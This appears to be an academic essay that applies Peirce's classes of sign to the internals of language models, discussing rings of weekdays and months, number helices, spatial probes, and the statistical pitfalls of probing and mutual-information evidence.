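Published claims about which kinds of sign AI systems use seem to conflict, partly because they take different things as the sign and its object. Ilya Levin of the Holon Institute of Technology argues that generative AI works through indices. Catherine Legg's chapter "Peirce and generative AI", in *Pragmatism Revisited* (Lane, 2026), argues that it has captured a form of symbol but no other kind of sign. Legg argues that language models lack indices to connect them with particular things in the world and icons to hold them to logical structure.

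*Beyond Tokens* (2025), a preprint that proposes "Large Semiosis Models", describes language models as closed symbolic systems that handle the outward forms of signs with little connection to concepts or things. Its example is a passage that uses "bat" for both a baseball bat and an animal. According to the preprint, a model should correctly answer which one the player gripped, but would do so from statistical patterns among words. A correct answer alone cannot establish this explanation, because the network might have separate features for the two kinds of bat. A researcher would need to examine its activations to find out.

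A third verdict comes from an exchange that Gary Richmond forwarded to a Peirce mailing list in February 2025. A list member named Ulysses argued that language models are diagrams of language, and therefore icons, for much the same reason that Peirce counted algebra as iconic. Legg replied that in a real diagram, some parts of the structure force others to be a certain way. In Legg's view, the combination of a statement and its negation is rare for a language model, but not impossible. This is an objection to calling the whole model an icon, but a particular set of features could still have a structure that constrains what the model does. Researchers would have to test each set separately.

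Other papers apply Peirce's classes to a system's inputs or to the messages between systems. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) classifies prompts and treats the model's response as the interpretant. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) studies messages between artificial agents and counts a message as an index of the sender's private state to the extent that the state causes the message.

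| Source | Sign | Object | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin, on threshold logic | The boundary a classifier draws | The classes it separates | Symbol in few dimensions, index in many |
| Levin, on navigational thinking | A word's embedding | How people use the word | Index |
| Legg | The language a model handles | Things in the world and logical relations | Symbol only |
| Ulysses | The whole trained model | Language | Icon |
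| *Emergent Language* | A message from one agent | The sender's private state | Index, as far as the state causes it |

Levin and Legg can therefore both be partly right. The vector for "king" could be an index of how people use the word without being connected to any particular king.

Levin's *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* starts with a classifier for logical AND, which has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and answers yes if their sum is at least 1.5. Levin calls this classifier a symbol because its boundary expresses a fixed rule. Cover's theorem shows that in 10,000 dimensions, a single boundary can be found for almost any division of up to 20,000 points into two groups. Levin argues that what the boundary separates then depends on the data, and compares the boundary to a weathervane that points differently at different times.

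Wind moves a weathervane, but new data do not move the boundary of a trained classifier. The data only determine which side of the boundary each input falls on. The same is true of a classifier for AND, which outputs yes for (1, 1) and no for (1, 0). Peirce's definition of an index requires the object to affect the sign. Dependence on context is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since a bullet hole is an index although it stays the same in every later context, and the word "bank" is a symbol although its meaning changes with context. In a trained network, the input changes the activations, so they are better candidates for indices than the boundary is.

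Levin makes a better argument in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* by applying Peirce's requirement. Training places the vector for "king" according to how the word occurs with others, such as "queen" and "throne", across a huge body of text. Levin concludes that the word's use has really affected the vector, though he acknowledges that this influence is statistical and less direct than wind on a weathervane. On this account the vector is a lasting trace of what formed it, like a bullet hole.

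This argument may show that the vector is an index of past usage, but it does not rule out that the vector is a symbol. Real camels also affect uses of the word "camel", through what people know about camels, yet Peirce still classed the word as a symbol.

No published work appears to sort a network's individual features into icons, indices and symbols. Levin's verdict on the vector for "king" comes closest, but that vector probably combines several features. Silver and Mitchell describe how subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This suggests the "king" vector contains separate parts for royalty and gender, and each part would need its own test.

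## Icons: features laid out like the thing they stand for

Only a set of features can be a diagram, and language models contain several candidates, such as weekdays arranged in a ring and numbers arranged along a helix. It is harder to show that the models use these layouts. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models use less of the weekday ring, the best-known case, than earlier work implied.

### Structural correspondence

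Philosophers call what a diagram shares with its object a structural correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines it as a relation-preserving map, which pairs internal vehicles with external things so that relations among the vehicles preserve relations among the things. In symbols, let *f* assign a vehicle *f*(*a*) to each object *a*. Pick a relation R among the objects and a relation S among the vehicles. The map preserves structure if, for every pair of objects,

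R(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

R and S can be quite different relations. In Williams's example, each place cell in a rat's brain is most active when the rat is in one particular location. Cells for adjacent places have strong connections, so connection strength among the cells corresponds to nearness among the places. For relations that come in degrees, a looser version is usually enough, in which things that are closer together get vehicles that are closer together.

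The map specifies what "similar relations" means in Peirce's definition of a diagram, but it doesn't include his requirement that something use the likeness as a sign.

### The week as an example

Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 can represent the days of the week in order. Neighboring days are 360 ÷ 7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, and the straight-line distance between two days *k* steps apart is 2 sin(180° × *k*/7). If the days were instead seven vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, every pair would be the same distance apart, √2.

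| Days apart | Distance on the ring | Distance with seven directions at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Two | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Three | 1.95 | 1.41 |

A reader can tell the days of the week apart whether they are laid out on a ring or along directions at right angles to each other. On the ring, days that are closer in the week are also closer together. With directions at right angles, Monday is as far from Tuesday as from Thursday, so the distances don't preserve the order of the days.

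The ring also supports calculation. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is four steps around, at about 205.7 degrees. "Three days after" is a rotation by three steps, or about 154.3 degrees, which completes the circle and lands on Monday. That answer doesn't have to be stored, because the ring, like Peirce's pair of equations, can be used to work out facts that weren't used to build it. A network that represented the days as seven directions at right angles could still do the sum, but it would have to learn the order of the days separately.

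Even a perfect ring shows only that the days form a cycle. It doesn't fix which point is Monday or which way time runs, because moving every label one step around or reversing their order leaves the distances between days unchanged. Something besides likeness has to attach the labels, such as the fact that text about Monday produces one of these activations and not the others.

### Rings of days and months

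In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such rings in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped directions learned by sparse autoencoders that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had rings for days and months. The grouping used no information about the calendar, which supports the result, but the researchers picked out these groups by eye and plotted the dimensions that showed the circles most clearly.

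To check whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's openly available models, got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, and random guessing would average 7. GPT-2 has the ring but can't do the task, so its ring isn't for this task.

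In Mistral and Llama, on a question about Monday, for example, they moved the activation to the point on the circle where a formula put another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the model's answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day the model worked from.

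This is good evidence that the model uses the position on the circle to identify which day the question is about, but it doesn't show that the model gets its answer by rotating the circle. The model could instead work like a clerk who reads a name off a dial and then looks up the answer in a separate book. Moving the pointer would change the clerk's answer, but the clerk would do just as well with the names in a different order, as long as the pointer was at the right name. To show that the circle works as a diagram, an experiment has to show that the relations among its points matter. Moving one point to another may show only that the points work as labels.

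### Numbers on a helix

The case for a layout in use is better for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the activation for a number *a* is close to a combination of one straight component, proportional to *a*, and positions on four circles:

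cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the number of steps in a full turn. A line plus one circle gives an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. The version with four circles is called a generalized helix.

This layout could add 8 and 5 by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 5 is at 180. The sum is 468 degrees, or 108 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. On the circle with two steps, 8 is at 0 degrees and 5 is at 180, so the sum is at 180, which means odd. The circle with 100 steps gives the approximate size of the answer. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so the circles with fewer steps help to separate 13 from 12 and 14.

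Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the activation for the first number with the position their formula gave, and measuring how much this restored the model's preference for the right answer. In GPT-J the fitted helix scored 7.21, against 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This control is similar to the shuffled-label test for an icon, but it measures what the model does and not just how well a curve fits. They also found that the activation just before the answer is close to the helix position for *a* + *b*.

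The helix may not fully describe how these models represent numbers, because a general-purpose summary of the activations worked better on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5. For addition, though, the intervention supports the claim that these models use relations among the positions.

### A ring of months that does not do the sum

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 into February. It does this instead of turning the ring of months six steps, which would be a natural method if models can add numbers by adding angles.

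Part of the evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never gave a month. The sums also distinguish 3 from 15, which a ring with twelve positions couldn't do because both numbers would share the point for March. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the copied activation produced the correct sum, 30, in 63 percent of the interventions.

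The addition happens mostly in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that work with circles of 2, 5, 10 or more steps, as in the number helix. They also handle months, weekdays and hours. A ring for the answer doesn't reliably appear at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, after the addition is done.

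This model has a ring of months but calculates with a different diagram, one of decimal arithmetic. The result is compatible with the earlier interventions, because Engels and colleagues moved the position of the starting day or month in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues also find a ring. Later layers could use that position as a label, much as the clerk does, and turn it into a number. Converting August to 8 and 14 to February still requires the order of the months. The ring might help with either step, and the study leaves open how the second one works. It covers one model and only questions that count forward.

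### Between Monday and Tuesday

A ring of seven points is a diagram of a list of days. If the ring were continuous and the space between Monday and Tuesday also stood for something, such as late Monday night, it would be a diagram of time. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" shifted the activation toward Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation along it in small steps. The model's answers passed through the days in order. Moving the activation in a straight line across the ring made the answers jump between days that are not neighbours. They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. The model's answers have a layout too.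 When it mostly answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. For weekdays, distances along the curve of activations matched distances along the curve of answers with a correlation of 0.99. For ages, the correlation was above 0.99 along the curve but 0.36 for straight-line distances.

These experiments intervened at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains before the answer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made the same kind of intervention at layer 2 and measured its effects downstream. The effects changed little while the activation was near one of the seven days' positions on the ring, and quickly between them. Part of this pattern comes from the words for the days in the model's output, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words.

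They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
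- **Uncertainty.** A sentence that is unsure between two days might be expected to land between them. Instead, the activation stayed in line with one of the days and moved toward the centre of the ring.
- **Ordinary text.** In nearly 50,000 excerpts from the web that end in a weekday, the activations were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together without turning the ring.

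I think the ring works well as a diagram of the week because its seven separate stops match the list of weekdays, which has no entry between Monday and Tuesday. It is weaker as a diagram of continuous time, since the researchers added the curve between the stops to join the seven points.

### Maps and timelines

In an earlier study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude or date from the activations. In the largest model, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation in coordinates for places around the world, but only 36 percent for places in New York City.

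Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map even if the model has none. Suppose a model has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan", at right angles. A latitude probe can give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Japan direction a weight of 36, which puts every French city at 46 degrees north and every Japanese city at 36. The model would encode only which country each city is in, and the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

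Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by training probes without any places from one country and then using them to predict where those places are. On an error measure where 0.5 is chance, the largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong place. They could not have done this well if the model had only a list of countries, but the model could also have features for larger regions, and Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence.

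A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that track place or date, and report that simple interventions supported the neurons' importance. An effect from one neuron can show that the model relies on that neuron, but not that it relies on distances between cities. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, has since used their data to find curved layouts for time and space in Llama 2-7b. The curves describe the layout in more detail, but fitting them to the activations does not show that the model uses that layout.

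Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer with probes for latitude and longitude in two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. As Williams describes the intervention, they pushed a city's activation away from the position that matched its true coordinates. The models then became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activation toward the correct position helped only slightly. This is the right kind of evidence, because the answers were better when the activation matched the map more closely. But a model could also name the country using country labels. Asking which of two cities is nearer to a third would test the distances more directly.

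### Goodman: resemblance runs both ways

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance cannot be what makes one thing represent another, because resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A portrait represents a duke, but the duke doesn't represent the portrait, although each resembles the other equally. Nöth (2018), in *The semiotics of models*, reports that the philosopher Max Black noted the same asymmetry in scale models, where a toy aeroplane is a model of the real one and not the reverse. In another of Goodman's examples, a tailor's swatch shares the colour and texture of the roll of cloth without denoting the roll.

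The ring of days and the week share a structure, so resemblance alone doesn't determine which is a sign of the other. Peirce's requirement that a sign be used as one answers this objection. A model that works out dates from the ring is using the ring as a sign of the days. A researcher who uses the calendar to predict where Thursday's activation will lie is instead treating the calendar as a sign of the ring.

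### Newman: some match can always be found

The mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. If all we know about some things is that there is a relation among them with a certain structure, we know almost nothing beyond how many there are. For example, we could declare that the first of the seven directions at right angles is "next to" the fourth, the fourth next to the second, and so on around all seven. That relation has the structure of the week, and we could define one like it on any seven things.

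The objection depends on being free to choose any relation. If the relation is fixed as distance between activations, most labellings fail. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven points on a ring. Only 14 of them keep neighbouring days next to each other, because Monday can go at any of the seven points and the other days can follow in either direction. A random assignment therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of keeping the weekly cycle. For the twelve months, 24 assignments out of 479,001,600 work, or about 1 in 20 million.

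Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest round trip through the average activations of the seven days, measuring distances in the full activation space rather than on a chosen flat slice. Of the 360 possible round trips, ignoring direction and starting point, the shortest followed calendar order. This held for every ring they fitted.

A ring is weaker evidence if a researcher searched many layers and slices to find it, and weaker still if it came from a supervised probe, which has even more freedom. Seven directions at right angles, one for each day of the week, have no order, yet a probe can produce a perfect ring by sending the first to 0 degrees, the second to 51.4, the third to 102.9 and so on. It can do this equally well for any of the 5,040 ways to assign the days to the angles. A ring learned from labels is therefore poor evidence that the model arranges the days in a ring, unless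 the probe does much worse with shuffled labels or correctly places a day that was left out of its training.

### Williams: the match has to explain success

According to Williams, even a structural correspondence that is not a coincidence can ground representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that the relations among the vehicles must affect later processing. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and those differences might match some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Williams adds that intervening on single activations doesn't settle this, because the question is whether processing is sensitive to the relations between activations. The number helix does well by this standard. The ring of months in Llama-3.1-8B does poorly as an explanation of how the model adds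 months, even though intervening on single positions has large effects.

The second part is success relevance, which means that the system must do better because the vehicles match this particular object. The distances among the states of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances among its own states. The asteroids would still have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

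What counts as success for a language model depends on its training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital, though it correctly predicts what people are likely to write. That answer is a success if the model was trained only to predict the next word, but a failure if people then trained it further by rating its answers for honesty and helpfulness.

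A model trained on text might copy the structure of text. For example, activations for colour words partly match the similarities among colours. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the model could be relying on patterns of word use that happen to match the colours.

Williams proposes adjusting the layout to match the world more closely, then adjusting it to match the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more. The test needs a case where the world and the text call for different layouts. For example, people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. The intervention of Chen and colleagues covers only half of this, since they varied the match with real coordinates but not the match with patterns of words.

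### Where the rings come from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) made the worry about text more pressing by showing that simple word statistics are enough to produce circles of months, curves of historical years and coordinates that a linear probe can read. Its simplest models learn a vector for each word only from how often words occur near each other, and the months form a circle even though these models do no date arithmetic.

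The explanation is that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A made-up example for the week shows how this leads to a ring. Give each pair of days a score for how strongly they go together in text: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one step apart, 0.3 for two steps and 0.1 for three. The best layout for these scores is a combination of three rings, which go around once, twice and three times per week. The spread along ring *n* is proportional to

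1 + 2 × [0.6 cos(*n* × 51.4°) + 0.3 cos(2*n* × 51.4°) + 0.1 cos(3*n* × 51.4°)].

This gives 1.43 for the first ring, 0.32 for the second and 0.25 for the third. The first ring, which puts the days in calendar order, accounts for 72 percent of the total, so it dominates any plot. If every pair of different days had the same score, the three rings would be the same size and all the days would be equally far apart, as they are when each of the seven days has its own direction at right angles to the others.

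In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that correlations among words also produced cyclical layouts in small networks that compress lists of the words in a passage.

The rings may still be about the year, and not only about text. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the ring of months survived in vectors of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. A model could place December near January because both occur with words about snow and cold, even if no sentence ever mentioned both. The seasons influence what people write, which in turn shapes the layout. But this explains where the ring came from, and doesn't answer Williams's question of which match explains the model's success.

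For some layouts, it may be hard even in principle to separate resemblance to a thing from resemblance to the way people write it. The helix for numbers has circles with 10 and 100 steps because people write numbers in base ten, and a quantity has no last digit until it is written down. The helix is therefore at least partly a diagram of decimal numerals, which suits a model that has to answer in them.

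### Similar layouts in different models

Some researchers compare models with each other to connect their layouts to the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between models of text and models of images, because they all approach a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers usually look for evidence of this by checking whether two inputs that one model represents as similar are also represented as similar in another.

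Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement doesn't show what the models represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain activation, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the activation stands for dogs and is sometimes wrong, or stands for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. Finding exactly the same activation in a second model wouldn't answer the question. Landau and Keren want researchers to look at what later parts of a model do with an activation and how that contributes to the model's success or failure, which is close to what Williams asks for. Goodman's point also applies here, because matching rings of weekdays in two models resemble each other but don't represent each other.

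The measurements support less agreement than the hypothesis claims. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the greater chance of accidental matches in larger models. According to Landau and Keren, much of the reported convergence then disappeared, and what remained was mostly agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe the problem using a ranking of criteria for agreement. The hypothesis claims agreement by the most demanding criterion, but its evidence comes from overlap between neighbours, which is one of the least demanding.

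The days of the week show how much these criteria can differ. Suppose one model places the days on a ring and another places them on a straight line from Monday to Sunday. Tuesday through Saturday have the same two nearest neighbours in both models, and Monday and Sunday each have one of their two in common, so 12 of the 14 neighbours match, or 86 percent. But Sunday and Monday are next to each other on the ring and at opposite ends of the line, so only the first model has a diagram of a repeating week.

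Similarity measures can also miss what matters in a model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on new inputs, but the simple property accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5 percent. By standard measures, this network looked very similar to one that had learned only the simple property. Networks trained on the same complicated property did not look particularly similar to each other.

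When researchers are searching for icons, two models may therefore appear to share a picture of the world because they share its simplest features. A layout that stands out in a plot also need not be the one the model uses. A researcher who had only plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the months would have found a ring, and would have had no reason to suspect that the model answers questions about months by adding in base ten.

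## Indices: features set off by the thing they stand for

A ring of months can match the calendar even when the model is processing no text. Peirce required an index, by contrast, to be "really affected by" the object it stands for, and he added that this effect, not any resemblance to the object, makes it a sign.

Most published claims about features are roughly that a feature fires, meaning its activation rises above zero, when a text has some property, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The evidence is usually that the two occur together. Peirce relied on similar evidence for some everyday indices. He called a man's rolling gait a probable indication that the man is a sailor, presumably because life on a moving deck produces such a gait. An old injury could produce it too, so even if the gait and the occupation occur together fairly often, a particular man's gait may have nothing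 to do with the sea.

### Counting activations

Two things covary when knowing about one changes the odds of the other. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 passages through a model, 200 of them in French, and counts how often a feature is active. These counts are invented:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not French | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

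The feature is active on 90 percent of the French passages and 5 percent of the others. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, score features by the difference between two such rates, which here is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

How often a feature fires on French text is different from how often the text is French when the feature fires. This feature fires on 180 of the 200 French passages, or 90 percent, and 180 of the 220 passages that activate it are French, or 82 percent. The second figure also depends on how common French is. Suppose only one passage in a thousand were French, and the feature still fired on 90 percent of French passages and 5 percent of the others. In a million passages, it would fire on 900 French ones and 49,950 others, so about 98 percent of the passages that activate it would be in another language.

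Mutual information measures covariation with a single number. It compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if the feature and the language were independent:

I(*F*; *X*) = Σ p(*f*, *x*) log₂ [ p(*f*, *x*) / (p(*f*) p(*x*)) ]

The sum runs over the four cells of the table. For French passages that activate the feature, p(*f*, *x*) is 0.18, while independence would give 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044. The combination is about four times as common as chance predicts, and it contributes 0.18 × log₂ 4.09 = 0.366. The four cells together give

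0.366 − 0.059 − 0.086 + 0.216 = 0.437 bits.

Before looking at the feature, the researcher has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether a passage is French, and the feature removes about 61 percent of it.

The mutual information between the feature and the language is 0.44 bits in either direction. "Really affected by" has only one direction, as fire affects smoke but usually not the reverse. The mutual information would also be 0.44 bits if the feature responded to accented letters and to nothing else about French. Translating passages helps to show that French affects the feature, but the researcher also needs to try English passages with many accented letters.

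### Messages between two agents

Covariation is better evidence when an experimenter controls the object. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, the software randomly gives each of two artificial agents one of three private states. At every step an agent sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence, and each agent has to act on both its own state and its partner's. The agents start with no language and learn from a shared reward.

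The researchers count a token as indexical if it meets three conditions. Its mutual information with the sender's own state must be much greater than with the partner's state. An observer who knows the sender's state must learn almost nothing more about the token from the rest of the sender's situation. And cutting off the messages must make the agents do worse. The researchers take the word "indexical" from the philosophers David Kaplan and John Perry, who studied words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. They did not mean these conditions as a version of Peirce's test, but the experiment suits that test. Because the software draws the states at random, a hidden third factor is unlikely to produce both the state and the message, so their covariation is good evidence that the state affects the message.

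The agents met the first condition in all ten training runs. Messages raised their accuracy on the partner's state from 33 percent, which is chance, to 91 percent. But each run settled on a different code. When the researchers paired senders and receivers from different runs, the average benefit from communication was close to zero, and in 51 of 90 pairings the messages made things worse. So a token can carry a lot of information about the sender's state even when a receiver from another run takes it for a sign of a different state.

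In some experiments from this study, noise replaced the sender's chosen message with a random token with a probability of 25 percent. A probe could identify the transmitted token from the sender's internal state about 75 percent of the time, even though the network had computed that state before the noise occurred. The probe did well because the intended token usually got through, and a second probe could read the intended token perfectly. Successful decoding is therefore not enough to make the state an index of the transmitted token, because that token could not have affected the state.

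### How easily a boundary separates labels

Probes can also separate labels that have nothing to do with the activations. A linear probe looks for a flat boundary with the activations for one label on one side and those for the other label on the other side. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points allow such a boundary. For *N* points in *n* dimensions and a boundary that passes through the origin, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the number as

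C(*N*, *n*) = 2 × [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *n*−1) ].

"5 choose 2" means the number of ways to pick two things out of five, which is 10. The points must be in general position, which rules out special alignments. In four dimensions, for example, no four points may lie on one boundary through the origin.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some boundary can produce. If one of the boundaries that produce it can pass exactly through the new point, then a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a chosen point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer:

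C(*N*+1, *n*) = C(*N*, *n*) + C(*N*, *n*−1).

Five points have 30 separable labellings in four dimensions and 22 in three, so six points have 30 + 22 = 52 in four dimensions. The formula gives the same result, 2 × (1 + 5 + 10 + 10) = 52. For twelve points in four dimensions, it gives 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) = 464.

| Points in four dimensions | Possible labellings | Separable labellings | Share |
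|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 464 | 11% |

If a researcher labels six activations by tossing a coin, a boundary will separate heads from tails four times out of five. Many probes also have an adjustable offset, which lets the boundary miss the origin and works like an extra dimension. The number of separable labelings then rises to 62 for six points and 1,124 for twelve.

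The same pattern holds in any number of dimensions. Every labelling is separable when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half are when there are twice as many points as dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a boundary can therefore perfectly separate 4,096 passages into any two groups, even if the groups are chosen at random. Levin's paper on threshold logic uses the example of 20,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, where exactly half the labellings are separable. By the formula, nearly every labelling would be separable with 19,000 points, and almost none with 21,000.

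Real activations are not in general position, because related texts produce related activations. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that this makes fewer labellings separable and the exact number harder to find. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit, but it is high enough that a perfect score on the passages used to fit a probe means very little when there are few passages.

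### Held-out data and control tasks

The standard precaution is to fit the probe on some passages and test it on others. If the labels were assigned by coin flip, the probe should do no better than chance on the second set, however well it fitted the first.

Held-out data do less to rule out shortcuts that work on both the training and held-out sets. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to deal with one such shortcut, memorising the label of each word. Suppose a probe has to predict whether each word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be in group A and "run" always in group B. A probe can do well on new sentences only by memorising which word has which label, because the labels follow no other pattern. Hewitt and Liang called the gap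 between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. If a probe scores 97 percent on nouns and verbs and 95 percent on the random groups, most of its success could come from memorising words.

A probe's score should also be compared with a baseline. In the study of the two agents, a probe for detecting noise before it occurred was right 70 percent of the time, but always answering "no noise" would have been right 75 percent of the time.

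Other shortcuts depend on the test material. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares how a Polish language model's activations spread out for names it knows and for invented names. The invented names differed slightly in length from the real ones. For athletes, token count alone distinguished known names from invented ones with a score of 0.68 or 0.61, depending on the tokenizer. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group ranks above a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. To avoid invented names, the researchers also compared known names with the names of real but obscure people and places. The spread of the activations distinguished these two groups with scores from 0.97 to 1.00, so name length cannot be the main explanation.

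Even a probe that passes all these checks may detect something the model makes little use of. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, they took the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin something like "I don't know". This margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, but it favoured an answer on 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

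Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that influence the margin by learning how far to turn each part up or down. About 5 percent of the parts mattered in a typical model. To check this, they compared the effect of removing those parts with the effect of removing random ones on held-out questions. Parts that favour answering tend to act early, while parts that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly. A small classifier using the activations of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's margin did. The activations were better evidence about the questions than the models' behaviour was, much as a bullet hole can be good evidence of a shot even if nobody has seen the hole.

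Nguyen and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality, which says that no calculation on an activation can add information about the question. If the margin carries some information about whether a question has an answer, the activation it comes from must carry at least as much. The network computes every activation from the text, so by the same rule the text carries at least as much information about its own language as any French feature does. Mutual information therefore can't explain why anyone should look for the sign in layer 12 rather than in the text. Features are interesting because later layers can use them easily, which is a fact about those layers.

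### From coconuts to the word "coconut"

The objects so far have been properties of a text. A feature for coconuts is harder to classify as an index, because coconuts don't act directly on a language model trained only on text. They affect people, who write about them, and training on that writing adjusts the model's weights and forms the feature. This causal chain explains why the model has the feature. The feature becomes active through a second chain, when someone types "coconut" and the token activates it.

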